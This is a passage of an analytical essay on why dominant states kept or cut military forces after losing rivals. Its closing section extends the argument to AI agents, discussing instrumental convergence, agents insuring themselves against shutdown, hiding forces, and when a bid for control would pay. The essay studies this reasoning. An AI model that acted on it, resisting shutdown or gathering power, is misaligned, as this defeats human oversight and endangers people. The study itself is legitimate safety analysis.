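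In the model, a government starts rebuilding at the first warning. But Britain moved slowly for about three years after it dropped the Ten-Year Rule. If a power gets five years' warning and wastes three, it has only two years to rebuild, and in the table that difference changes the better choice from cutting forces to keeping them. A government therefore has more reason to keep its forces if it expects its successors to hesitate.

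Nobody knows the probability of a new rival very precisely either. With five years' warning, the power should keep the force if the yearly chance is above 3.3 percent, and with two years' warning the threshold is 1.7 percent. Great rivals appear at most a few times a century, so a government can hardly tell from history whether its own risk is 1 percent or 4. *Radical uncertainty and pragmatism* (Stein, 2024) considers how leaders should respond to threats when they have no reliable probabilities. Such leaders can use the model to see which facts matter, but they can't use it to settle the decision.

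The model also leaves out the possibility of losing everything. If an enemy could overrun the country in the first year of a war, rebuilding later would be useless, and the loss would not grow by a steady 10 a year. A power with a strong neighbour on land should therefore insure itself more heavily than one behind an ocean. The model also assumes that old forces will still be useful when the rival comes. A fleet can rot or go out of date before then, and replacing it raises the premium.

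Finally, forces can also chase pirates or help after a disaster, which makes them more worthwhile than the model suggests, but they can turn out to be much less worthwhile because they let a government fight wars it would otherwise have avoided.

### Keeping competitors out

In the insurance model, rivals appear by chance, but the argument for dissuasion is that they choose to compete and that a large enough lead will persuade them not to. Dissuasion would therefore lower *h*, the chance of a rival. With two years' warning, a force that halved this chance from 2 percent to 1 percent would cost 1.2 a year to keep, compared with 1.6 for cutting it. With five years' warning, even perfect dissuasion would only break even, because keeping the force and cutting it would each cost 1 a year.

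Firms sometimes keep spare capacity for the same reason. Suppose a firm has a market to itself and earns 100 a year. If a competitor enters and they share the market, each earns 40. The firm could instead cut its price and sell far more, so that the competitor loses money, but without a spare factory the firm would earn only 20. The competitor knows the firm would rather share, so it enters.

Now suppose the firm has already built a spare factory, which costs it 30 a year whether it uses the factory or not. Before paying that 30, the firm would earn 50 from fighting and still only 40 from sharing. It would therefore fight, so the competitor stays out. The firm earns 100 − 30 = 70, which is more than the 40 it would have earned by sharing without the factory.

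This works because the firm would be better off fighting once the competitor arrived. If fighting earned 35 instead of 50, the factory would be an expensive bluff. The competitor also has to know about the factory, and the firm must be unable to recover its money by selling it, or it might sell the factory instead of fighting.

A military lead can discourage rivals under similar conditions. A great navy takes a challenger many years and a great deal of money to build, and it is a poor investment if the dominant power will respond by building more. The political scientist William Wohlforth made roughly this argument about the United States in 1999. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* quotes his view that weaker states will side with the strongest one as long as "the expected costs of balancing remain prohibitive", where balancing means arming or forming alliances against it.

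In the early 1990s, American planners hoped that even the ability to rebuild military forces would discourage rivals. That ability is harder to make credible than an existing fleet, because rebuilding depends on whether future voters will pay for it.

The comparison with firms fails when a potential rival is frightened. A firm that stays out of one market can invest its money in another, but a country can't move away from a dangerous neighbour. In *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth*, Castillo, Lowell and colleagues (2001) examined why Germany, France, Russia, Japan and the United States increased their military spending between 1870 and 1939. They divided each country's history into three periods and concluded that fear of foreign threats helped drive the spending in 12 of the 15 resulting episodes, and ambition in nine. They warn that a build-up meant to deter an ambitious state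 can start an arms race with a frightened one. Their judgements come from short case studies and often combine several motives, but the findings suggest that dissuasion could easily backfire.

A state can also become a potential rival without deciding to compete, by growing richer, and a large fleet does not stop that. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro concludes that the United States can keep its military lead only if it stays militarily engaged in the world and accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China.

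It's hard to tell when dissuasion has succeeded. Germany and Japan did not try to match the United States in the 1990s, but they might not have tried even without being dissuaded. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, quotes a senior European diplomat who said, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." The diplomat preferred a distant leader to a nearby one, which is different from being too intimidated to compete.

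### What realists expect

In international relations, realists hold that states must protect themselves because no higher authority will. They disagree about how much power a state should want. Defensive realists, such as Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, think too much power can make a state less safe. Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, think a state is safest when it is the strongest.

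Waltz argues that a very strong state frightens other states, which then arm or combine against it. Gowan explains in *A Calculus of Power* that, in Waltz's view, great powers know this and therefore tend to accept the existing balance and act defensively. One might expect a defensive realist to predict that a power without a rival will cut its forces and avoid alarming anyone.

Waltz did not predict this for the United States. He thought a steady threat produces a steady policy, and its absence "permits policy to become capricious". Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in 1991 that he was running out of enemies and was "down to Castro and Kim Il Sung". According to Waltz, the United States then used its power when it felt like it. It did little about the war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an election issue, and then acted to preserve its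 leadership in Europe rather than to protect itself. Waltz had hoped in 1993 that America would show forbearance, but wrote that he "would not bet on it".

Kenneth Waltz thought the American lead would be short. He argued that dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and that other states worry about unbalanced power even when the dominant state behaves well. He expected China and Japan to restore the balance. He was right that China would become a great power, but Japan is still an American ally.

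Jervis's *Unipolarity* (2009) gives a reason to doubt that fear of a backlash would restrain the United States. He argues that no other state or likely coalition can threaten the core security of a sole great power, and that standard balance-of-power theory does not imply that a coalition will form against it. Its other interests may still be at risk, and it may try to expand rather than protect what it has. If Jervis is right, a power that loses its rival also escapes the main danger that made restraint sensible, so defensive realism explains why it could disarm safely but not why it would choose to.

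In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, Mearsheimer makes five assumptions: no authority stands above states, all states have some ability to attack, none can be sure of another's intentions, survival is their main goal, and they plan fairly sensibly. Future intentions are especially hard to judge because nobody knows who will govern another country in five years. He concludes that a state is safest when it is much stronger than any possible enemy.

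On Mearsheimer's theory, a dominant power still has a reason to keep arming after its rival collapses. He thinks the most a state can achieve is to dominate its own region, as the United States does in the Americas, because oceans make distant great powers hard to conquer and nationalism makes even weak countries hard to rule. It must then stop any other great power from dominating another region, since a state with no dangerous neighbours is free to send its forces far from home and could cause trouble in the Americas.

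Mearsheimer points out that the United States helped defeat imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, the four states that came close to regional dominance in the twentieth century. He also cites the leaked 1992 defence guidance and the 2002 National Security Strategy, both of which said the United States should remain on top. Mearsheimer and Byun (2026) make the same case for preventing China from dominating East Asia, against what they see as modern academic scepticism.

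This theory fits American policy over the twentieth century better than it fits the years just after a victory. Mearsheimer counts the Soviet Union as a possible regional hegemon from 1945, yet the United States kept demobilizing until 1947, rearmed only to a limited extent in 1948–49, and put off large-scale rearmament until 1950. Britain's decision in 1922 to accept a navy no larger than America's also fits the theory poorly, though offensive realists could reply that Britain couldn't afford to do otherwise.

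Even offensive realism doesn't imply that a power needs unlimited forces. In *We Asked John Mearsheimer*, Mearsheimer calls the United States "remarkably secure" and says it has no need to pursue global domination. He sees one meaningful threat to it, a state that might come to dominate Europe or Asia. No state was close to doing that in 1995, so the theory is compatible with either keeping most of the Cold War force or sending much of it home until such a threat appeared.

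### The choices of a sole great power

Monteiro gives a more specific account, in which a sole great power can follow one of three strategies. In defensive dominance, it tries to preserve existing borders, alliances and its own lead. In offensive dominance, it tries to change at least one of these in its favour. In disengagement, it lets other states change them.

Monteiro expects a new sole great power to choose one of the two kinds of dominance at first. The alliances it inherits from the old rivalry keep it involved abroad, and it may also be tempted to reshape the world while nobody can stop it. Later, it may disengage because its wars have overextended it or turned its own people against the policy. Monteiro says this change is not inevitable and can vary by region. The United States largely withdrew from Africa after leaving Somalia in 1994, but stayed in Europe and East Asia.

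Old alliances give a power a reason to keep its forces even if it fears no rival and nobody at home profits from military spending. The United States had promised to defend Japan because of the Soviet Union, but the promise remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. A government may keep such a promise because breaking it would make its other promises less believable.

Defenders of these commitments say they also keep the peace between other states. Wohlforth thinks a single dominant power can limit regional rivalries because everyone knows that whichever side it joins will win. Monteiro partly agrees, since he expects disengagement would make wars between other major powers possible. But he thinks dominance brings a different kind of war, between the dominant power and weaker states.

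A small state threatened by one of two great powers can ask the other for protection. If there is only one great power, the small state must give in or arm itself. It can't be sure what the dominant power intends, so it may well arm. The dominant power then treats the new weapons as a danger and may go to war to remove them.

Monteiro reports that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 percent of them. Great powers spent 18 percent of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, and 16 percent during the Cold War. The contrast is weaker than it looks because he has only one great power to count after 1990, and 11 of its 13 years at war come from the unbroken fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. The American response to a single terrorist attack therefore accounts for most of the difference. Still, the wars are good evidence that a power can keep finding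 enemies after it loses its great rival.

### When commitments create threats

A power that promises to defend another country acquires that country's enemies. It may then station troops nearby, and those troops need protection too. Each step can be a sensible response to a real danger, but the power faces that danger only because of the previous step.

This makes the threat-tracking hypothesis hard to test. Suppose a power sends a fleet to a distant region, a local state buys missiles that could sink it, and the power builds better defences against them. Its spending has followed a real threat, as the hypothesis predicts, but the threat arose only because the power sent the fleet.

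A country can also keep forces abroad while its reasons for doing so change. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, Eugene Gholz writes that Americans first feared the Soviet Union and then, after 2001, terrorists. As the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down, the debate turned to economics. In 2011 President Barack Obama linked the American military presence in Asia to jobs and growth at home, on the theory that war there would hurt the American economy.

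Gholz thinks this theory is wrong. A country at war consumes more than it produces, so it has to import goods, borrow money and sell assets cheaply. Neutral countries can profit from all three. They lose some trade, but they can usually find other suppliers and customers, so the cost is only the difference between their best arrangement before the war and the best one available afterwards. He argues that neutrals gain slightly on average.

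Gholz's opponents, Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and Wohlforth, argue that American forces reduce competition between other states and help sustain the world economy. His argument is strongest for a limited war that the United States can stay out of. It is weaker for a war that would draw the country in or involve nuclear weapons, because preventing one might well be worth the cost of some forces.

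### Who gains from the budget

A town with a shipyard loses a great deal if the yard closes, while each taxpayer elsewhere saves very little. The workers, the owners and the local legislator therefore have a much stronger reason to fight the closure than taxpayers have to push for it. Officers have similar reasons to defend the units in which they made their careers.

Budgets also change slowly because contracts and careers last for many years. Castillo and colleagues found that the best predictor of a country's military spending in any year was its spending the year before. Studies of many countries showed that this would be true whether or not spending followed threats. Long contracts and careers can explain why cuts take several years, but they can't by themselves explain why a force is still there after twenty, when every contract has run out and most of the officers have retired.

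Higgs (1988) thinks American officials had an unusual advantage in defending military budgets. Voters can't check claims about a foreign army against their own lives, as they can with claims about schools or food prices. In his account, a small group of officials, advisers and arms contractors held nearly all the important information after 1947, and much of it was secret. Nobody could say how much safety an extra billion dollars would buy, so it was hard to prove that any request was too large.

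Higgs lists a series of supposed gaps between American and Soviet strength and says all of them were false alarms. Officials warned that the United States had fallen behind in bombers in the mid-1950s and in missiles between 1958 and 1961. Warnings about antimissile defences and first-strike missiles followed.

These examples show that officials exaggerated a real rival, which is easier than sustaining a budget without one. Eswaran (2024), in *A Theory of Hegemon-Provoked Instability*, sets out the mechanism in a mathematical model of a dominant power, its ally and their adversary. The dominant power judges its security as follows:

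perceived security = own spending + ally's spending − *θ*(1 + *μ*) × adversary's spending

Here *θ* measures how much harm each dollar of the adversary's spending does, and *μ* measures how much the arms industry and its political allies exaggerate that harm. If the adversary spends 40 and *θ* is a half, the true loss of security is 20. If *μ* is also a half, the loss looks like 30, and the government buys more weapons than it should. The industry can exaggerate the threat because governments depend on its expertise to judge threats as well as to supply weapons.

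In this model, an exaggerated threat can also become partly real. When the dominant power arms more, its adversary has more to gain from arming, so both spend more. Eswaran distinguishes this exaggeration from what he calls threat escalation, in which the dominant power deliberately creates instability and so makes the danger real.

Eswaran's results depend partly on his assumption that only the dominant power has an arms industry that exaggerates. The model also explains less about a power without a rival than one might expect, because the last term is zero if the adversary spends nothing, however large *μ* is. This kind of exaggeration can make a weak enemy look strong only if that enemy spends something on arms.

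### "You Never Know"

A power without a rival can keep arming because it is uncertain what threats it will face. Benjamin Friedman and Harvey Sapolsky of MIT argue in a 2006 essay, summarized in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Attack of the Killer Unknown*, that American planners had found an opponent called "You Never Know". In their account, planners had to prepare for terrorists, failed states, missiles and large foreign armies, so no number of weapons could be enough.

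Friedman and Sapolsky argue, without accusing officials of lying, that people who write military strategies learn to emphasize threats because a democratic government has to justify what it spends, and threats justify military budgets. These strategists spend their time thinking about how to remove dangers rather than how likely the dangers are. News coverage then gives the public an exaggerated sense of risk.

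Professional habit is a more plausible explanation than deceit for a policy that lasts for decades, since thousands of people can share a habit without keeping a secret. It is also harder to correct. An official who ignores a danger that turns out to be real may lose his career, while one who prepares for a danger that never arrives can say that the preparation worked.

The essay also shows how risky it is to dismiss hypothetical rivals. Friedman and Sapolsky wrote that China was spending a tenth as much as the United States on defence and might never be able to spend half as much. By SIPRI's figures, China spent more than a third as much in 2025. The two ratios may use different estimates of Chinese spending, so the change could be smaller than it looks, but the forecast now looks much less safe.

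Their advice is sounder than their forecast. They say a government should weigh the probability of a danger, the harm it would do, and the cost and effectiveness of preparing for it. The insurance model requires much the same information. Their argument is compatible with keeping forces against a possible future rival, provided someone has first worked out what the protection is worth.

### Taxes, debt and voters

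Military budgets sometimes fall, so the people who gain from military spending do not always get their way. Higgs, a strong critic of those people, accepts that large cuts disprove the idea that they control policy. By his figures, American military purchases fell by 29 percent, adjusted for inflation, between 1968 and 1976, while the Soviet Union was still a rival. That cut was nearly as large, proportionally, as the one around the Soviet collapse.

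Part of the fall came from leaving Vietnam. Higgs attributes most of the cuts after 1972 to a public and a Congress that had turned against militarism and the Cold War. Taxpayers were also becoming restless. Voters can therefore bring about a large cut even when their country still has a rival, so a cut after a rival's collapse doesn't prove that the collapse caused it.

Casualties turn people against wars faster than taxes do. Higgs cites the political scientist John Mueller, who found that public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. A peacetime army has few casualties, so it doesn't provoke this opposition until the government sends it to fight. That fits Monteiro's expectation that a sole great power might disengage after a series of wars, rather than when it first becomes dominant.

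Leaders also worry about the cost of arming. In 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a committee recommended a large American military build-up. President Dwight Eisenhower resisted, partly because he feared that the public would not pay for it. Debt also made British ministers after 1815 and Truman after 1945 reluctant to spend on arms.

Other government programmes compete with the military for money, but a build-up does not necessarily shrink them. Higgs found that when the military's share of American output rose by one percentage point between 1948 and 1986, the private share fell by about one point, while other government spending did not systematically fall. Officials who ran schools or roads therefore had little reason to oppose a build-up. They had more reason to support cuts, because social spending rose when military spending fell, according to Granese and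 colleagues.

Success makes these pressures stronger. Higgs quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who observed that the longer a force seems to deter an enemy, the easier it is to believe that a slightly smaller one would do. But in a crisis, people are much more willing to trust their leaders and pay. The budget may therefore drift down for years and then jump. Whether a power appears to have disarmed or stayed armed would then depend on whether its spending is measured before or just after a jump.

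### Telling insurance from inertia

A power that keeps forces as prudent insurance should behave differently from one that keeps them because nobody can bring themselves to cut them.

| Evidence | If the forces are insurance | If the forces survive through inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Planning papers | Officials estimate warning and rebuild times, then choose the force | Officials choose the force, then look for reasons |
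| What survives the cuts | Whatever takes longest to rebuild | Whatever has the strongest supporters |
| Good news about warning time | Forces shrink | Forces stay and officials find a new reason for them |
| Signs that the forces alarm others | Officials change them or offer to limit them | Officials cite the alarm as a reason to add more |

Real cases often fit more than one explanation. Britain seems to have kept its battleships after 1815 as insurance, but that doesn't explain many of the officers it kept on half pay. Inertia seems to explain why the American Navy kept twelve aircraft carriers, though a careful planner might have kept them too, because carriers take many years to build.

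The most useful evidence would come from cases where insurance and inertia would lead to different cuts. Closing a factory with many political supporters because the government could easily build another would suggest insurance. If the government kept a popular regiment that it could replace in a year but let a small group of irreplaceable engineers go, inertia would be the better explanation.

Total spending doesn't show what the money buys, so it can't explain why a power without a rival would keep arming. Suppose two powers cut their budgets from 100 to 65 after a rival collapses. One spends the remaining money on research, shipyards and experienced officers, while the other spends it on bases it no longer needs. The two would look the same in statistical studies of military spending, although only the first could rebuild quickly.

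The total also doesn't show whether the premium was worth paying, because that depends on warning time and rebuild time, which don't appear in a budget. In the insurance model, the same force at the same price was a waste with five years' warning but a bargain with two.

Even detailed planning records may show both institutional self-interest and military need. Reconstitution was partly a way to give the reserve forces a new job, but that doesn't make it a bad plan. A shipyard's owners will lobby to keep it open whether or not the country could build another in time, so their lobbying is weak evidence of whether the country needs it.

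## Would an AI agent have the reasons that states had to disarm?

States usually disarmed because their forces cost money that somebody wanted to spend on something else. An AI agent that had already achieved its only goal might not want anything else, in which case it could keep adding to its security indefinitely.

### The argument from a bounded goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) predicts that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also benefit from more space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal.

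Omohundro adds that economic competition and evolution correct only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, while a self-improving AI would consider every possible vulnerability and fix those that did not take too many resources to fix. He means flaws in the AI's own reasoning, not enemies, but an agent that treated outside dangers the same way would arm against hypothetical rivals as well as real ones.

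In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He thinks many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival and resources, among other things, because these improve an agent's chances of getting what it ultimately wants, whatever that is.

Bostrom applies this even to an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making the thirty-second, the agent can't be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or some of the paperclips may be defective. It could use more resources to check, and then to check again. Each check would raise its chance of success by less than the one before, but the gain would never reach zero. If the agent always chooses whatever gives the best expected result, and loses nothing by checking, it has no reason to stop.

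Bostrom writes that an agent that cared only about its home planet would still have a reason to gather resources from elsewhere and build "ever-more robust defenses" around the planet.

Bostrom later considered two obvious fixes. Designers could count any number of paperclips within a set range as success, but the agent could still doubt that it had hit the range. Or they could have it stop searching once it found a plan with a 95 percent chance of success. He replied that the first such plan it finds might use every available resource. That shows the second fix could fail, but gives little idea of how often.

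### What if security is free?

Bostrom's paperclip example assumes that extra resources have no relevant cost to the agent. The effect of that assumption is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose an agent devotes an amount *Q* of resources to security, which reduces its chance of failure to 1 percent divided by *Q*. Suppose also that each unit of resources makes failure more likely in some other way, by *k*. The agent's total chance of failure is then approximately

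0.01/*Q* + *kQ*

and this is lowest when *Q* is the square root of 0.01/*k*. If *k* is 0.0001, the best *Q* is 10. If *k* is a hundred times smaller, the best *Q* is 100. There is no upper limit only if *k* is exactly zero.

An agent with a bounded goal would seek unlimited security only if security took no resources. This limit is only partly reassuring, because it rises as security takes fewer resources, and Bostrom expects the resources needed to fall a long way. He imagines a self-copying space probe, which would let an agent colonize much of the universe by building and launching just one. He accepts that agents without such technology may often find it not worth acquiring more than they have.

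The insurance model gives the same result. For an agent that has met its goal and has no other use for its resources, the premium, *c*, is about zero, so the agent should keep its force if the force reduces any risk at all. In the earlier example, a dominant power with five years' warning did better by cutting its force. If its premium were zero, it should keep the force even if it expected a new rival only once in a million years.

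The loss also has to matter to the agent. If the agent takes over a factory, the factory's owner may lose a great deal, but that affects the agent's choice only if the agent cares about the owner or fears what the owner will do.

### Money, debt and soldiers' families

The main limit on the armed forces of dominant powers was competing uses for money, since a state always has roads to build or taxes to cut. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would also face competing uses, because every guard would use up metal that could have become paperclips. It would still want unlimited resources, but it would spend most of them on its goal and only some on security. An agent whose only goal was bounded and already finished would have no competing uses, so in this respect it would be less like a state.

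Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1945 were burdened by debt because both had borrowed heavily to fight. An AI agent may not have borrowed anything, but if it runs on rented computers, someone has to pay the bill each month and may well want to spend less.

Copies of a program also have no families who want them home. Protests by American soldiers and their wives forced the Army to speed up its demobilization in 1946, and an agent whose guards were all software would face no such protests. But the protests probably affected how quickly the Army shrank more than how small it became, so their absence may matter less than the absence of competing demands for money.

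### Deadlines

Elected leaders have good reason to cut forces that protect against distant dangers, because they get the savings now and a later government will face the danger. An agent that pursued the same goal for a century would not have that reason. Bostrom expects agents to protect their goals from change, because a future self with a different goal would not pursue the current one.

An agent that cares less about the future might still expand. Bostrom considers one that discounts future resources at a steady rate, so that a planet it acquires in a hundred million years is worth almost nothing to it today. He points out that the resources needed to send the probe at that time are also worth almost nothing to it today, so the expedition could still be worthwhile.

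A deadline would do more to remove an agent's reasons to stay armed. An agent that must make 32 paperclips by Friday, and cares about nothing afterwards, gains nothing from defences it would need only after Friday. It might still do harm before then, but it would have no reason to plan for a rival that could appear in twenty years. An agent that must make sure 32 paperclips always exist would have such a reason, because its goal is just as small but can never be finished.

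National security is also a job that no state can finish, so the history of dominant powers is a better guide to AI agents that protect or maintain something than to agents with a task that ends.

### Stored power

Most of the US Army's leftover tanks no longer worked by 1950. A copy of a program doesn't decay like this and costs very little to store, which is a reason to keep it.

But much of an agent's power would depend on things that go out of date. Chips wear out, and newer ones outperform them. A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it, and a security flaw becomes useless once someone fixes it. An agent with a stockpile of old software could run into the problem that Hume saw in Britain's reserve fleet, but much sooner. It would have to keep renewing its forces, so staying armed would take more resources than storage alone.

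### Guards that need guarding

An AI agent's own forces could also threaten it, as the legions could have threatened Augustus. If the agent created millions of copies or assistants to protect itself, it would have to be sure that none of them would turn against its goal.

Bostrom describes a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals that can decide policy for the whole world, and lists reasons why it might choose not to develop a technology. For example, a singleton that is unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could contribute to its collapse, as a world government might avoid ones that would make rebellion easier. He also notes that no arms race would force a singleton to develop a technology.

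Even an agent with one small goal would care about the risk that disloyal guards could destroy its paperclips. This risk gives the agent a reason to stop adding guards at some point, though it could also try to solve the problem by adding more guards to watch the others.

### Provoking others

Of the pressures on states to disarm, fear of a hostile reaction is probably the one that applies best to an AI agent. The agent only has to recognize that people who feel threatened may act against it, even if it doesn't care about anyone else.

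In the insurance model, suppose that keeping the force raises the yearly chance of a rival from *h* to *h′*. With a premium of zero, the agent should keep the force if

(*h′* − *h*)*M* < *hL*(*r* − *w*)

The left side is the extra loss the agent should expect from conflict that the force provokes, and the right side is the expected loss it avoids by being ready. In the earlier example with five years' warning, *h* was 2 percent and the agent would need eight years to rebuild. If the premium were zero, the agent should keep the force unless keeping it raised the chance of a rival to 5 percent or more. If it could rebuild within its warning time, the right side would be zero, and even a slight provocation would be reason enough to disarm.

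Much therefore depends on *r* − *w*, the gap between rebuild time and warning time. An agent with computers available could copy itself in hours, whereas Britain needed years to build a fleet. It could also watch for rivals more closely than any intelligence service. Both abilities would favour disarming. But chips and power stations still take years to build, and a rival made of software could also appear quickly. If rebuild time falls from eight years to one while warning time falls from five years to a week, the gap shrinks from three years to just under one, so the agent would still have a reason to keep forces.

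Someone might also switch the agent off in seconds, and it couldn't rebuild anything while it wasn't running. An agent with a job still to do would be like a country that an enemy could overrun at once, so it should insure itself heavily against shutdown if it can do so without provoking one.

The agent might try to avoid provocation by hiding its forces. Hidden forces still work as insurance, but they can't dissuade anyone who doesn't know about them, just as a secret spare factory can't keep a competitor out of a market. People who discovered the forces would probably be more alarmed than if the agent had never hidden them.

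An agreement might work better, like the one that limited warships on the Great Lakes. States find such agreements difficult because they can't be sure of each other's future intentions. Bostrom suggests that some AI agents could do better by making promise-keeping one of their final goals and letting others inspect their goals to confirm this. But the same technique could make threats more credible. Omohundro notes that an agent might adopt a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so leaves it worse off, and reveal that desire as a deterrent.

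People would find it harder to bind themselves in return. A government that promised never to switch off a harmless agent could lose the next election, and its successor could break the promise. The agent would then face the uncertainty about others' intentions that Mearsheimer thinks drives great powers to seek superiority, even if its own intentions were perfectly clear.

### Bostrom on why human organizations held back

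The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to prevent the rise of a rival, a case Bostrom discusses in the fifth chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on the chapter, explains that some prominent people wanted to use the monopoly this way. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported preventive nuclear war, as did John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory.

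A gentler proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' veto over punishing violators. Stalin rejected it because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union. Although the plan would in principle have made everyone safer, it looked to him like a way to make American superiority permanent.

Bostrom gives several reasons why human organizations with a decisive advantage tend not to seize control of everything. People rarely bet all their money on an even chance of doubling it, because the second million is worth less to them than the first. They may also have limited goals, follow rules that forbid certain actions, or be unsure what would happen. Conspirators who take power have to worry that a smaller group among them will then take it from the rest. Conquest can also kill many people and cost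 a great deal of money.

He thinks these restraints could be much weaker in an AI. It might value additional resources as much as those it already had, and it could understand the likely results of its actions better than a human conspirator. If it were a single agent, it would have no partners to betray it. And if it had a large enough technological lead, it might disarm everyone else without killing anyone, which would remove much of the downside.

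The American case is a poor test of restraint, because the United States may never have had a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion led by KatjaGrace (2014), one commenter argued that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and industry, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The first American arsenal was also tiny. Another commenter, Larks, replied that attitudes to risk still matter. The United States probably would not have attacked if it had an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI that was indifferent to risk and wanted the whole universe might have.

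That reply depends on the AI wanting the whole universe. An agent with a bounded goal would behave more like the United States. Suppose the agent either achieves its goal or doesn't, with a 99.5 percent chance of achieving it if a bid for control succeeds and no chance if the bid fails.

| Chance of achieving the goal without a bid | Greatest risk of a failed bid worth taking |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% |
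| 90% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 49.7% |

An agent that is already nearly certain to achieve its goals would gain very little from a takeover and could lose almost everything, so it would refuse even an attempt with a 99 percent chance of success.

This also helps to reconcile two of Bostrom's claims: that bounded goals are one reason human organizations hold back, and that a bounded goal would not stop an AI from expanding without limit. Both can be true because a bounded goal discourages risky expansion, but not expansion that is safe and requires no sacrifice.

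The last row is more worrying because an agent that expects people to switch it off before it finishes its task has much more to gain from a desperate gamble. The same is true of threatened states, and Castillo and colleagues found that fear drove more military build-ups than ambition did. If the comparison holds, making an AI agent feel insecure could be as dangerous as giving it a large goal, though feeling secure would not make it give up power it could keep without sacrificing anything.

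### Do most goals favour power?

Bostrom's thesis is about what would be useful for a wide range of goals, and philosophers have since tried to work out how much it predicts. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that rational choice would still bias it towards some kinds of action, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow doesn't think seeking power is one of them.

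The bias against chance may matter more here than the disagreement over power. A guard, a backup and a second inspection of the paperclips all leave less to chance, so an agent could build up its security without any general tendency to want power. Whether it would do so still depends on the resources a guard would require and the agent's other options.

Tarsney defines power more precisely, in terms of the set of results an agent could bring about, each with some probability. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers everything the other does and something more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the situation that gives it more power. If the extra options improve the agent's prospects in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose that situation. It would also accept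 a small risk of a bad result to get there.

If disarming means giving up options and getting nothing in return, these results favour keeping the forces. But real disarmament usually opens some options as it closes others. The Rush–Bagot agreement took away Britain's ability to fight on the lakes at short notice, but gave it a quieter border and more money for other things. Each choice gave Britain options that the other didn't, so this kind of comparison can't rank them. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs like this, and shows that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and be something most agents would pursue.

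He thinks the theory predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That fits the history reasonably well. States near the top still had neighbours, taxpayers and allies to consider, and their choices varied widely. None of them came close to absolute power, so their choices don't show what an agent would do if nobody could retaliate.

### How much would an agent have to care?

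Tarsney's results concern agents with random goals, but developers try to choose the goals of the systems they build. Tarsney says he is unsure whether training can reliably give an agent the right limits.

Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to show that AI agents would care so little about such things that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to gain power.

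This objection removes the assumption of free security, because an agent that minds harming people has a reason not to take things they need. That reason could still be too weak. In the example with *Q* and *k*, an agent that cared a hundred times less about the harm would take ten times as much.

A bounded goal makes Thorstad's case stronger, however. If an agent is already 99 percent sure of success, more security can raise its chances by at most one percentage point. It would choose not to disempower humanity if it thought doing so was even one-fiftieth as bad as failing at its task. An agent with an open-ended goal could always find a gain large enough to outweigh its concern for people.

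Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This looks more like a navy keeping its carriers after their original purpose has gone than like the careful calculation Bostrom describes. Similarly, an agent that always did better in training with more computing power might keep collecting it out of something like habit.

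Thorstad thinks more capable systems, with broader training, are less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is decent evidence that the model understood limits its instructions didn't state, but weaker evidence of how an agent would act over months of work with real resources.

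Developers could also train an agent to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for this in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which is listed on the *Our research* page of Forethought, a group that studies preparation for advanced AI. Suppose an agent can have 1 unit for certain or a 1 percent chance of 1,000. If it values every unit equally, the gamble is worth 10, so it should gamble. If it values resources by their square root, the gamble is worth only about 0.3 and the certain unit is worth 1, so it should take the certain unit.

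Making an AI agent averse to risk would make it less likely to risk everything to seize control, but it could also make it take more precautions, just as people who dislike risk buy insurance. To keep the agent from building up its security endlessly, developers would probably also have to make it consider how its precautions harm other people, or give it a task with a clear end.

### What states kept when keeping was cheap

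Every dominant power had to pay to keep its forces, so the history can't directly test Bostrom's argument. But some parts of those forces were much cheaper to keep than others. As the insurance model predicts, Britain dismissed most of its sailors after 1815 but kept most of its battleships, which were cheap to maintain in harbour and slow to replace.

The United States took less care of its surplus tanks after 1945 because people were in a hurry to go home, although maintaining some of them would have cost little compared with its wartime budget. A calculating agent would be less likely to let useful equipment rust for that reason.

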